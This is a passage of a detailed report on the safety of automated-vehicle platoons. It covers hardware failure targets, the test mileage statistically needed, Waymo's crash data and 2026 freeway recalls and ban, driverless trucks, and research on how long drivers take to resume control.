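Electronic systems in today's cars already have a target close to the stricter figure. ISO 26262, the standard behind the safety levels in the US truck study, limits the rate of random hardware faults that could violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake unless commanded". *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limits in failures in time (FIT), where 1 FIT is one fault in a billion hours. Level D, the strictest, allows 10 FIT, and levels C and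 B allow 100.

The limit on catastrophic failures is lower for airliners, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). The table compares the four figures.

| Target | Rate per hour | Events a year in a million cars, 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: brakes lock on | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| ISO 26262, levels B and C: random hardware faults | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
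| ISO 26262, level D: random hardware faults | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Civil aviation: catastrophic failures | Below 10⁻⁹ | Less than one in ten years |

The rows measure different things. Hitchcock's target covers brakes that lock on for any reason, while the ISO figures cover only electronic parts that wear out or break at random. The ISO limits also apply to each safety goal separately, so a car with ten level D goals could have ten such faults per 100 million hours and still comply.

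The level also depends on the situation the engineers assume. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) assigns level C to some kinds of unintended braking. That may be reasonable in ordinary traffic, where the driver behind often has room to react. In a platoon the car behind is only metres away, so the same fault would probably need level D.

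The hardware figures also exclude software errors, which are design mistakes present in every copy of the program. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that manufacturers manage these mistakes through a rigorous development process and leave them out of the failure rate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard. Following them should reduce the number of errors, but it doesn't produce a failure rate to use in a fault tree.

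ISO 26262 also doesn't cover a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* gives brake systems and adaptive cruise control as examples of systems whose normal performance falls outside the standard. The standard therefore doesn't address whether 6 m is a sensible gap on a wet road.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even though no part has failed. Putze and colleagues give the example of a sheet of ice falling from a lorry. The car behind may keep its usual distance because it cannot detect the ice on the roof, or its designers may have specified a poor manoeuvre for avoiding the ice when it falls. They also found that ISO 21448 defines a hazard using the term "hazardous behaviour" but does not define that term, which makes it difficult to calculate a risk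 that everyone would accept as complying with the standard.

A platoon's electronics could therefore meet the 10 FIT limit while the platoon as a whole crashed far more often than that. Burst tyres, software errors and misjudged situations can also cause crashes, and there is no established way to calculate the rates of the last two in advance.

### What road mileage can show

Driving the cars and counting the crashes gives a crash rate that includes every cause. If fatal crashes occur at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a fatal crash the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how far a test fleet must drive.

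Zhao and colleagues explain that the 95% means a clean record that long would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the cars are safe enough. That chance would also depend on how much confidence the evidence from before the test justified.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), estimates that American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2025. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 (Fox 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, 2026). Motorways are safer than other roads, so platoons must be safer to match them. Hitchcock's figure for California's urban motorways in 1992 was 0.6. It is old and covers only one state, but it shows how much the target depends on which roads are used for comparison.

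| Comparison | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| All US roads, 2025 | 1.10 | 270 million |
| All US roads, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 290 million |
| California urban motorways, 1992 | 0.6 | 500 million |
| 100 times safer than all US roads in 2025 | 0.011 | 27 billion |

A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to cover 500 million miles. The last row is relevant because Zhao and colleagues mention goals of making self-driving cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than the average driver.

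Even these distances are optimistic, because they assume that no one dies during the test. Cars exactly as safe as the comparison would have only a 5% chance of completing the distance without a death. To have an even chance, they would need a death rate less than a quarter as high. One fatal crash would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, lengthening the motorway test from 500 million to 790 million miles.

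Platoons make the test even harder. The formula is based on the number of crashes, so it has to be adjusted for comparison with road statistics, which count deaths. If fatal platoon crashes killed three people on average, showing a rate below 0.6 deaths would take 1.5 billion miles. Five cars driving a mile together add five miles to the total, but they provide less evidence than five cars driving separately because they meet the same weather, road surface and traffic.

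The hourly targets also differ in how much testing they need. It takes 300,000 hours without a failure to support Hitchcock's figure of one failure in 100,000 hours, and 3,000 cars could complete that in a year at 100 hours each. At the same yearly rate, a million cars would take three years to support a figure of one in 100 million hours. Road testing before launch could therefore check Hitchcock's target, but a limit near one in 100 million hours would have to rest on tests of individual parts and a fault tree, which leaves uncertainty about shared causes of failure.

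One alternative is to expose few people until the evidence improves. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and others to expand a fleet in stages as its record of safe driving grows. This limits the harm if the cars are less safe than expected, but early passengers still take part in the test.

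### Why old miles count for less after a change

The 3/n formula assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that a new software version or a new kind of road can change that rate, and developers update automated cars frequently. Discarding all the old evidence after each change would make testing endless, but counting all of it could hide a new fault.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much evidence from past driving might still count when conditions change. In their example, an automated car drives in a city during winter and then in summer. The assessor is initially 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic situations, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs, 1,000 winter situations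 without a failure provided about as much evidence as 120 in summer. Further winter driving added less and less evidence.

That exchange rate applies only to their example, in which the car stays the same. They leave software updates to future work. Updates may be harder to assess, because fixing one fault can introduce another that nobody thought to look for.

A shorter following gap raises a different difficulty, because the method depends on good reasons to believe that the new conditions are no worse, and cutting the gap from 15 m to 6 m leaves less room to recover from almost every failure. Some of the old evidence remains useful. If the brakes locked on once in a million hours at 15 m, they will probably do so about as often at 6 m. But we can't tell from the earlier driving how many of those failures would now end in a collision, or how many small errors that once passed unnoticed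 would now cause one.

The evidence also needs to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. They found that records which count both kinds of failure together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In a platoon the two errors endanger different cars, so a single count of "braking errors" would be a poor guide to either risk.

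### How safe is safe enough?

The simplest standard is that automated cars should be safer than the average driver. If they are, replacing human drivers with them saves lives, and each year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe similar rules in other industries, including a principle in transport safety that a new system should be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

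How safe a platoon seems depends heavily on which average it is compared with. A platoon with 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would be safer than US roads as a whole but 50% more dangerous than the Californian motorways in Hitchcock's figures. Since platoons would run on motorways, the motorway rate is the fairer comparison. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person who joined a platoon that was slightly safer than average might be in more danger than before.

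That is the main argument for comparing automated cars with a careful driver instead. The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 can aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" or for safer roads overall. Careful drivers' death rate is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles they cover. If it were half the motorway figure, the test distance would double to a billion miles. The comparison also has to be based on results. No careful person would drive 6 m behind another car at motorway speed, so platoons would fail a standard that required them to behave like careful drivers.

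A system could meet both of these standards and still have rare, very large crashes. At 60 mph, the million cars in the earlier example cover 6 billion miles a year, and at the Californian motorway rate they would have 36 deaths. If the only fatal crashes were five pile-ups that killed six people each, the total would be lower, at 30. Hitchcock expected platoons to produce something like this pattern, with fewer fatal accidents and fewer deaths overall but more deaths in each fatal accident.

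A fixed limit on crashes that kill several people would address this directly. A limit at aviation's level of one in a billion hours would allow the million cars one such crash every ten years. The argument for a limit is that a pile-up can overwhelm the emergency services and destroy public trust, and that passengers can do nothing to protect themselves. A fault shared by many platoons could also cause several pile-ups before anyone found it. The argument against it is that a death in a large crash is no worse than a death in a small one. A system that cut yearly deaths from 36 to 10 would break the limit if all ten people died in one pile-up, and banning it would lead to 26 more deaths a year.

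That objection is strong when the total is well known, but the total for a new platoon would be estimated from fault trees, simulations and a few million miles of driving. Such evidence is most likely to miss rare, large crashes. It therefore seems reasonable to require both a death rate below that of ordinary motorway driving and a separate limit on multiple-death crashes, at least until platoons have covered enough miles to measure the total directly. Hitchcock regarded the level of such limits as a matter of policy, because each gain in safety costs money, reduces road capacity, or does both.

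## What does the road record show at motorway speed?

No one has published a crash rate for platoons, or for driverless cars on motorways. Driverless cars have a good record on American city streets, where they drive singly and usually more slowly. One company's robotaxis drove into closed motorway lanes so often in 2026 that California banned them.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash figures and compares them with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives the number of crashes per million miles.

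| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85%, which would still be a large improvement, to about 99%.

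The count was also about three in the previous edition, which covers the 220.6 million miles to March 2026. The next 50 million miles therefore seem to have added no serious crashes. The latest figures may still change, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury, and some reports arrive late.

Waymo does not give a separate figure for fatal crashes, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its record therefore can't yet show whether the cars meet a deaths-per-mile target.

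### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo's crash data comes from reports that operators of driverless cars must file under federal rules. The data for human drivers comes from police reports and state traffic estimates for the same counties. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo weights the comparison toward the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside the car.

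Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes where an airbag deploys. If police miss some of these crashes too, those comparisons are slightly unfair to Waymo.

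The method leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, neither the Waymo figures nor the human ones count the robotaxi. That matters little for most city crashes, but in a platoon the car that starts a pile-up may not be hit. The figures also combine every version of Waymo's software, so they describe an average of several systems rather than the one now on the road.

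The main limitation for motorway driving is that the human benchmarks exclude freeways, so the 95% figure applies only to city streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to report them separately when it has enough.

The reduction may be smaller on motorways, because much of it comes from avoiding crashes that seldom happen there. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars avoided, 63% were at intersections or involved pedestrians or cyclists. Motorways are already safer than other roads for human drivers, partly because they have few of these hazards, so an automated car has less room to improve safety there.

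### Rear-end crashes fall the least

Waymo has the smallest advantage in the type of crash that matters most for platoons. These are Waymo's figures for injury crashes up to June 2026.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
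| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The March edition also gave reductions of 48% for front-to-rear crashes and 96% for intersection crashes, so the difference is not specific to one quarter. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares human and driverless crashes, explains that a crash type that falls by less than the total makes up a larger share of the crashes that remain. Front-to-rear crashes account for about 17% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's.

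This is probably because an automated car can avoid hitting the car ahead but can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. Waymo's table does not separate these two kinds of crash. If most of the 88 crashes were caused by drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind, they are better evidence about human followers than about automated ones. In a platoon the car behind is also automated, so its driving system cannot be distracted. But Waymo's cars set their own distance from the car ahead, and their record does not show how they would perform at a gap of 6 m.

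Secondary crashes also fall by less than most other types. They are the closest thing in the data to a pile-up, though the table doesn't show how many vehicles each one involved. Four of the crash types are common on motorways: front-to-rear, side-by-side, single-vehicle and secondary crashes. Waymo had 125 of these in total instead of an expected 364, a reduction of 66%. A similar reduction on motorways would still be a substantial benefit, but the figure is only a rough guide because all of these crashes happened in city conditions, where speeds are lower and cars have more time to stop.

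### Independent evidence

Waymo's staff and partners produced much of the supporting research, although journals have reviewed the methods. One study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and used insurance claims instead of police reports. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. It had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

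Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places, and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The improvement is smaller than in Waymo's own figures, but the two results are compatible because the institute's measure includes crashes that only damaged property.

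The exception was Austin, where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The institute's data stop in 2024, when Waymo had probably driven few miles in the city, and cover a different kind of crash. Even so, the institute's result is a reason not to apply an average from several cities to a new city, let alone to a new type of road.

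A related objection from analysts, reported by Quartz (2026), is that Waymo's data come from urban roads the company has already mapped. A map is less useful when workers have just closed a lane, as Waymo's freeway service showed.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The service later covered freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

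The first recorded run of failures was in Phoenix, where one Waymo drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to the account of a Bay Area couple who said their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following.

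These 13 entries led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles, every Waymo car then capable of driverless freeway travel. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which could act separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car might therefore enter the closed lane to avoid a hazard in the open lane.

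Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The update was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed its procedures so that remote staff could help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

A separate recall in May concerned flooding. On higher-speed roads, a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop, even if the water was too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

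In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman doubted that Waymo was testing its repairs properly. He asked why the company had not treated its earlier quick fixes as recalls from the start, and how many other fixes had failed without attracting attention. He wrote this before the autumn, when the June remedy also proved inadequate.

Another 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 5 November, three drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it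 slow down. Waymo changed its operating conditions on 6 November to keep its cars away from closures, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo halted commercial freeway rides throughout the US the same day. The company continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The department will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter adds that Waymo's evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

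Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes had no finished remedy when the company announced it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other recall involved a collision, which happened after a Waymo followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

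### From near-misses to a crash rate

A car that enters a closed lane and leaves it safely has had a near-miss. To turn near-misses into a crash rate, one needs two further numbers:

crashes per mile = entries per mile × chance that an entry ends in a crash

The first factor is unknown because Waymo has not published how far its cars drove on freeways between 1 October and 9 November. If they drove 5 million miles, the eleven entries would amount to 2.2 per million miles. There would then be 2.2 crashes per 100 million miles if one entry in 100 ended in a crash, and 22 if one in ten did. For comparison, Hitchcock estimated about 4 moderate or worse injuries per 100 million miles on California's urban motorways. The comparison is loose because a crash need not injure anyone, but it shows that the result could be reassuring or alarming depending on the share of entries that end in a crash,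 which nobody has measured.

Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence about the second factor. If 24% of entries led to a collision, eleven in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The evidence is probably even weaker, because cars that enter the same closure on the same night face similar conditions. For example, several cars might get through safely because the workers were at the far end of the site.

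The counts also don't show whether the June update helped. There were 13 recorded entries in the roughly five weeks to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The recalled fleet was 16% larger by November, and Waymo had expanded its service area in August, so entries per mile may have fallen, but too slowly to satisfy the regulator.

Near-misses are more useful for identifying a particular hazard than for estimating how many people it will hurt. These showed that the cars could drive at speed into lanes where people were working, and that at least two rounds of corrections had not fixed the problem. A regulator has good reason to act on that before someone dies, especially since the people most at risk had not chosen to ride in a driverless car.

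The hazard would be worse for a platoon, because vehicles that rely on the leader to detect obstacles would follow it into the closed lane. If the leader then hit a parked lorry or a heavy barrier, the impacts would not be gentle, even with very short gaps between vehicles.

### When many cars make the same mistake

The entries came in clusters. Five cars made the same error on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November, together accounting for 18 of the 24 recorded entries. A common-cause failure would produce this pattern. The cars ran similar software, so a closure that caused an error in one car was likely to cause the same error in others.

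This makes the usual rate per mile less informative for a large fleet. Two fleets might each average one error per million miles, but if the second fleet's errors came seven at a time, it would have long periods without errors between clusters. A short trial could easily fall within one of those periods.

Many Waymo robotaxis also stopped in the street in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. The cars were working much as designed and could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, a small group that served all the cars. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and Waymo suspended its service.

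That incident happened on city streets, where a stopped car is mostly an obstruction, but on a motorway it is a serious hazard. A driver travelling at 108 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 100 m to stop. A fleet-wide fault could leave cars stationary in many places at once. Infobae reports that NHTSA's reviews of Waymo's software already cover unexpected blockages of public roads, and that remote help may come too late when conditions change suddenly on a fast road.

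If the cars in a platoon needed remote advice, they would all need it at the same moment. Stopping in the lane would be a poor fallback for them, so the design must allow the whole group to reach the hard shoulder or continue safely without help.

### Driverless trucks

Self-driving trucks have done a larger share of their mileage on motorways than self-driving cars have, because freight companies mainly want to automate long journeys between depots. Aurora Innovation, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began driverless freight runs on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, although the automated system kept driving.

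By early 2026 Aurora counted about 250,000 driverless miles and reported no collisions caused by its system. This is promising, but the distance is far too short to establish a low crash rate. Even if none of its trucks had been in a crash of any kind, 250,000 miles would support only an upper limit of about 12 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's city benchmark have fewer than 4 injury crashes per million miles. Comparing death rates would require hundreds of millions of miles.

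These trucks also travel singly, at ordinary distances from other traffic. Their record may eventually show how well automation detects debris or a stationary vehicle at motorway speed, which is useful evidence about the leader of a platoon, but it will not show how often a follower a few metres behind would hit the leader.

### The platoons now running

Today's commercial platoons consist of trucks, and most have a person in at least one of them. Kratos, an American defence company, makes a system in which an automated truck follows one driven by a person. The transport departments of Ohio and Indiana have supported its use for freight on Interstate 70, with a person supervising in the following truck. In China, companies have tested convoys with a driver in only the first truck, which would save labour as well as fuel.

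No crash rate exists for any of these platoons. The American follower has a supervisor who can intervene, so even a long record without crashes would partly reflect that person's work. A convoy with gaps of 30 m or more would also provide little evidence about cars 6 m apart.

Earlier demonstrations do not fill the gap. SARTRE's road train covered 200 km in Spain, and a run of that length without a crash would be unsurprising even if crashes happened once every 200 km on average.

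Platoons have a short road record partly because they have been a poor business. Peloton Technology, a Californian company, tried to sell American hauliers a system that linked two trucks while the second driver still steered. It had closed by the early 2020s, probably because the savings were too small to attract enough customers and investors. Daimler Trucks gave a similar reason for abandoning its platooning work in 2019. It had found that trucks saved less fuel than expected even in ideal conditions, and that they lost some of the saving whenever other traffic split the platoon and the follower had to accelerate to catch up.

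## How long does a driver need to take back control?

A driver who has been reading or playing a game usually takes about 3 to 8 seconds to resume control, and may need 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirrors and speedometer. A few drivers need more than 20 seconds to resume control. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in ten seconds.

These times come from experiments with cars driving individually at ordinary distances from other traffic, not the few metres kept in a platoon.

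### From the takeover request to full control

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the car signals that the lane markings are about to end. The driver must notice the signal, look up, put the tablet down and move hands and feet to the controls. To act sensibly, the driver must also work out where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving. After first steering or braking, the driver may still need some time to steady the car.

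In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed most of these steps for 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator, with the car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway. One group drove manually throughout. In the other three groups, the automation drove for about five minutes while people watched the road, read articles on a tablet or played Tetris. The table gives the times for the Tetris players, who were the most distracted.

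| Step | 90% of drivers had done this within | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3 to 4 s | 110 to 145 m |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 s | 215 to 255 m |
| Switched the automation off | 7 to 8 s | 255 to 290 m |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 s | 435 to 540 m |

The automation kept steering and braking over these distances until the person switched it off, so the car remained under control. The distances show how early the automation must detect that the driver needs to take over. If it detects an obstacle only 200 m ahead at 130 km/h, the driver has at most 5.5 seconds before the car reaches it. A driver who takes 8 seconds to resume control and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 370 m to stop, unless the automation has already slowed the car.

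Drivers taking back control start to steer or brake well before they are fully aware of the traffic around them. They can grasp a steering wheel or press a brake pedal almost without thinking because they have done so thousands of times. Understanding the traffic takes longer because they must look in several directions and watch each vehicle long enough to judge its speed. A driver may therefore brake before checking whether anyone is close behind.

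A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of awareness, since a person can look without taking much in. Drivers who already have control may also see no need to check their mirrors at once. Kuehn and colleagues found that distracted drivers made these checks up to 5 seconds later than people who had been driving manually. Even without automation, then, at least 7 of the 12 to 15 seconds would have passed before drivers checked their mirrors.

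Some drivers take back control without checking their mirrors. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues gave 49 people a simulated commute on five consecutive days, with automation available on a dual carriageway. On the fourth day, bad weather forced an unexpected takeover with 10 seconds' notice. Among drivers whose display only told them to resume control, fewer than 4% checked the left mirror before taking over. Among those whose display first told them to check for hazards, 36% checked it. Most drivers still didn't look, and the prompt did not clearly improve their driving just after the takeover.

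### What the main experiments measured

Many experiments put drivers under pressure by placing an obstacle a few seconds ahead. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, argued that most everyday takeovers would be less urgent, for example when a car approaches its exit. He tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h). A voice asked them to take back control about a dozen times in each drive, with no deadline, and he told them to do so only when they felt safe. In one drive they had nothing else to do, and in another they read a magazine.

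Eriksson also ran a road trial with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. The car's Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the drivers had to supervise it. An experimenter in the back triggered the requests, and a safety driver sat in the front passenger seat.

In *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied 17 Volvo employees travelling at 60 to 70 km/h on a Swedish test track. The participants played a game on a tablet while a hidden driver in the back seat imitated the automation. When they were asked to take back control, they were 9 to 11 seconds from a set of cones representing roadworks and had 6 seconds to switch the automation off.

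For *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, Naujoks, Mai and Neukum used a driving simulator that reproduced the car's motion. Sixteen people read magazine articles while the car drove itself at 50 km/h in dense traffic. The car requested a takeover at the moment it reached a situation it couldn't handle, such as the end of the lane markings. All the drivers saw a flashing symbol on the centre console, and half also heard a tone.

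Naujoks and colleagues measured how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel, while the other experiments in the table measured how long drivers took to switch the automation off. The last column shows how far a car would travel at 130 km/h during the slow times, although the cars in the experiments were travelling more slowly.

| Experiment | Before the request | Typical time | Slow end of the range | Distance at 130 km/h |
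|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehn and colleagues, simulator | Playing Tetris | 90% within 7 to 8 s | Some over 10 s | Over 360 m |
| Eriksson, simulator | No other task | Median 4.6 s | Slowest 25.8 s | 930 m |
| Eriksson, simulator | Reading a magazine | Median 6.1 s | Slowest 21.0 s | 760 m |
| Eriksson, motorway | Supervising the Tesla | Median 3.1 s | Slowest 15.4 s | 560 m |
| Pipkorn and colleagues, test track | Playing a game | Mean 2.9 to 3.5 s | One over 6 s | Over 215 m |
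| Naujoks and colleagues, symbol and tone | Reading articles | Median 2.0 s | 5% over 5.6 s | Over 200 m |
| Naujoks and colleagues, symbol only | Reading articles | Median 2.0 s | 5% over 21 s | Over 755 m |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, combining 129 studies. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the average times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 98 m in 2.72 seconds. The overall average is a poor guide to how much notice drivers need, because it combines different situations, warnings and definitions of a takeover.

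Handing control to the automation also takes time. In Eriksson's simulator, drivers took a median of 4.2 to 4.4 seconds, and the slowest took nearly 24 seconds. A lane reserved for automated vehicles would therefore need room for cars that had entered it but were still being driven manually.

### Why the design must serve slow drivers

Suppose that a car model issues a million takeover requests a year. Drivers would be late 100,000 times if the car gave enough notice for 90% of the requests, and 1,000 times if it gave enough for 99.9%. If it gave only as much notice as the average driver needs, they would be late about half the time. The number of crashes would depend on what the car did when the driver was late.

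Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also point out that the meta-analysis, which they helped to write, used the average time from each study, and that some drivers may have taken much longer. They note that collisions come from the unusually slow takeovers, which an average does not show. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of times tended to grow with the average, so a distraction that adds a second to the average takeover may add several seconds to the slowest ones.

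Eriksson recommends designing for the range of drivers, and refers to the usual practice of accommodating people between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which comes from fitting products to bodies of different sizes. That standard seems too lenient for takeovers, because a driver who responds too late may crash, whereas a tall person in a cramped seat is only uncomfortable. A driver's response time, unlike height, can also change from 3 seconds on one trip to 15 on another, so designers can't solve the problem by excluding a few slow drivers.

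The slowest time in a small experiment also understates how slow drivers can be. Eriksson's 26 people made roughly 300 takeovers in each simulated drive, so his slowest result happened once in about 300 attempts. Drivers in a large fleet would make that many takeovers every day, and some would eventually take much longer. Some of Eriksson's slow drivers may have chosen to wait, since he had told them there was no hurry, but a car cannot easily detect whether a driver is waiting, confused or asleep.

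For this reason, a longer warning isn't enough. The simulated car used by Kuehn and colleagues stayed in its lane, kept its distance and stopped if nobody took over within 10 seconds, and some drivers needed this. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that drivers need more than 8 seconds' notice for at least 90% of them to respond correctly, and that the automation must stay active until the driver is clearly ready.

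### What makes a takeover faster or slower

**Urgency.** Drivers respond faster when they have less notice. Eriksson describes an experiment by Payre and colleagues in which drivers took 4.3 seconds on average when they had 2 seconds' notice, and 6.8 to 8.7 seconds when they had 30. With 2 seconds' notice, the average response was still more than 2 seconds too late.

Drivers who take over quickly may drive worse. In a study by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds' notice responded sooner than those given 7, but also braked harshly, changed lanes abruptly and sometimes stopped for no reason. Damböck and colleagues found that people given 8 seconds drove about as well as those who had been driving manually throughout. The short average takeover times in urgent experiments therefore show how fast people can act under pressure, but a controlled takeover needs more time.

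Holding a phone or tablet slows a driver's takeover, and so does a task that requires looking away from the road, according to Zhang and colleagues. Reading a magazine added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time in Eriksson's simulator, partly because people had to put it down. Everyday belongings may add more. When Large and colleagues let people bring whatever they liked, some worked on laptops, leaned back in their seats or wore reading glasses that they had to take off before driving.

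Giving the driver a less absorbing task may help only a little. Kuehn and colleagues chose Tetris because it is hard to stop playing, but drivers playing it were only slightly slower than those reading. Watching the road helps much more. About 90% of drivers who watched the road had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds, though even they reacted later than manual drivers.

**Type of warning.** Sound or vibration works better than a visual signal alone. In a study by Naujoks and colleagues, the median takeover time was 2.0 seconds with or without a warning tone, but the slowest 5% of takeovers took more than 5.6 seconds with the tone and more than 21 seconds without it. Comparing only the medians would miss this difference. The 21-second figure depends on one or two takeovers, because the group without the tone made only 21 valid ones. Still, two drivers in the study took over too late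 on a bend and ended up in the next lane.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who have already made one takeover in an experiment are faster the next time. Practice also makes people more willing to stop watching the road. Over the five days of Large and colleagues' study, the share of time drivers spent looking at their phones, books and laptops rose from almost 70% to more than 80%. Regular users may therefore know what to do but be paying less attention when they have to take over.

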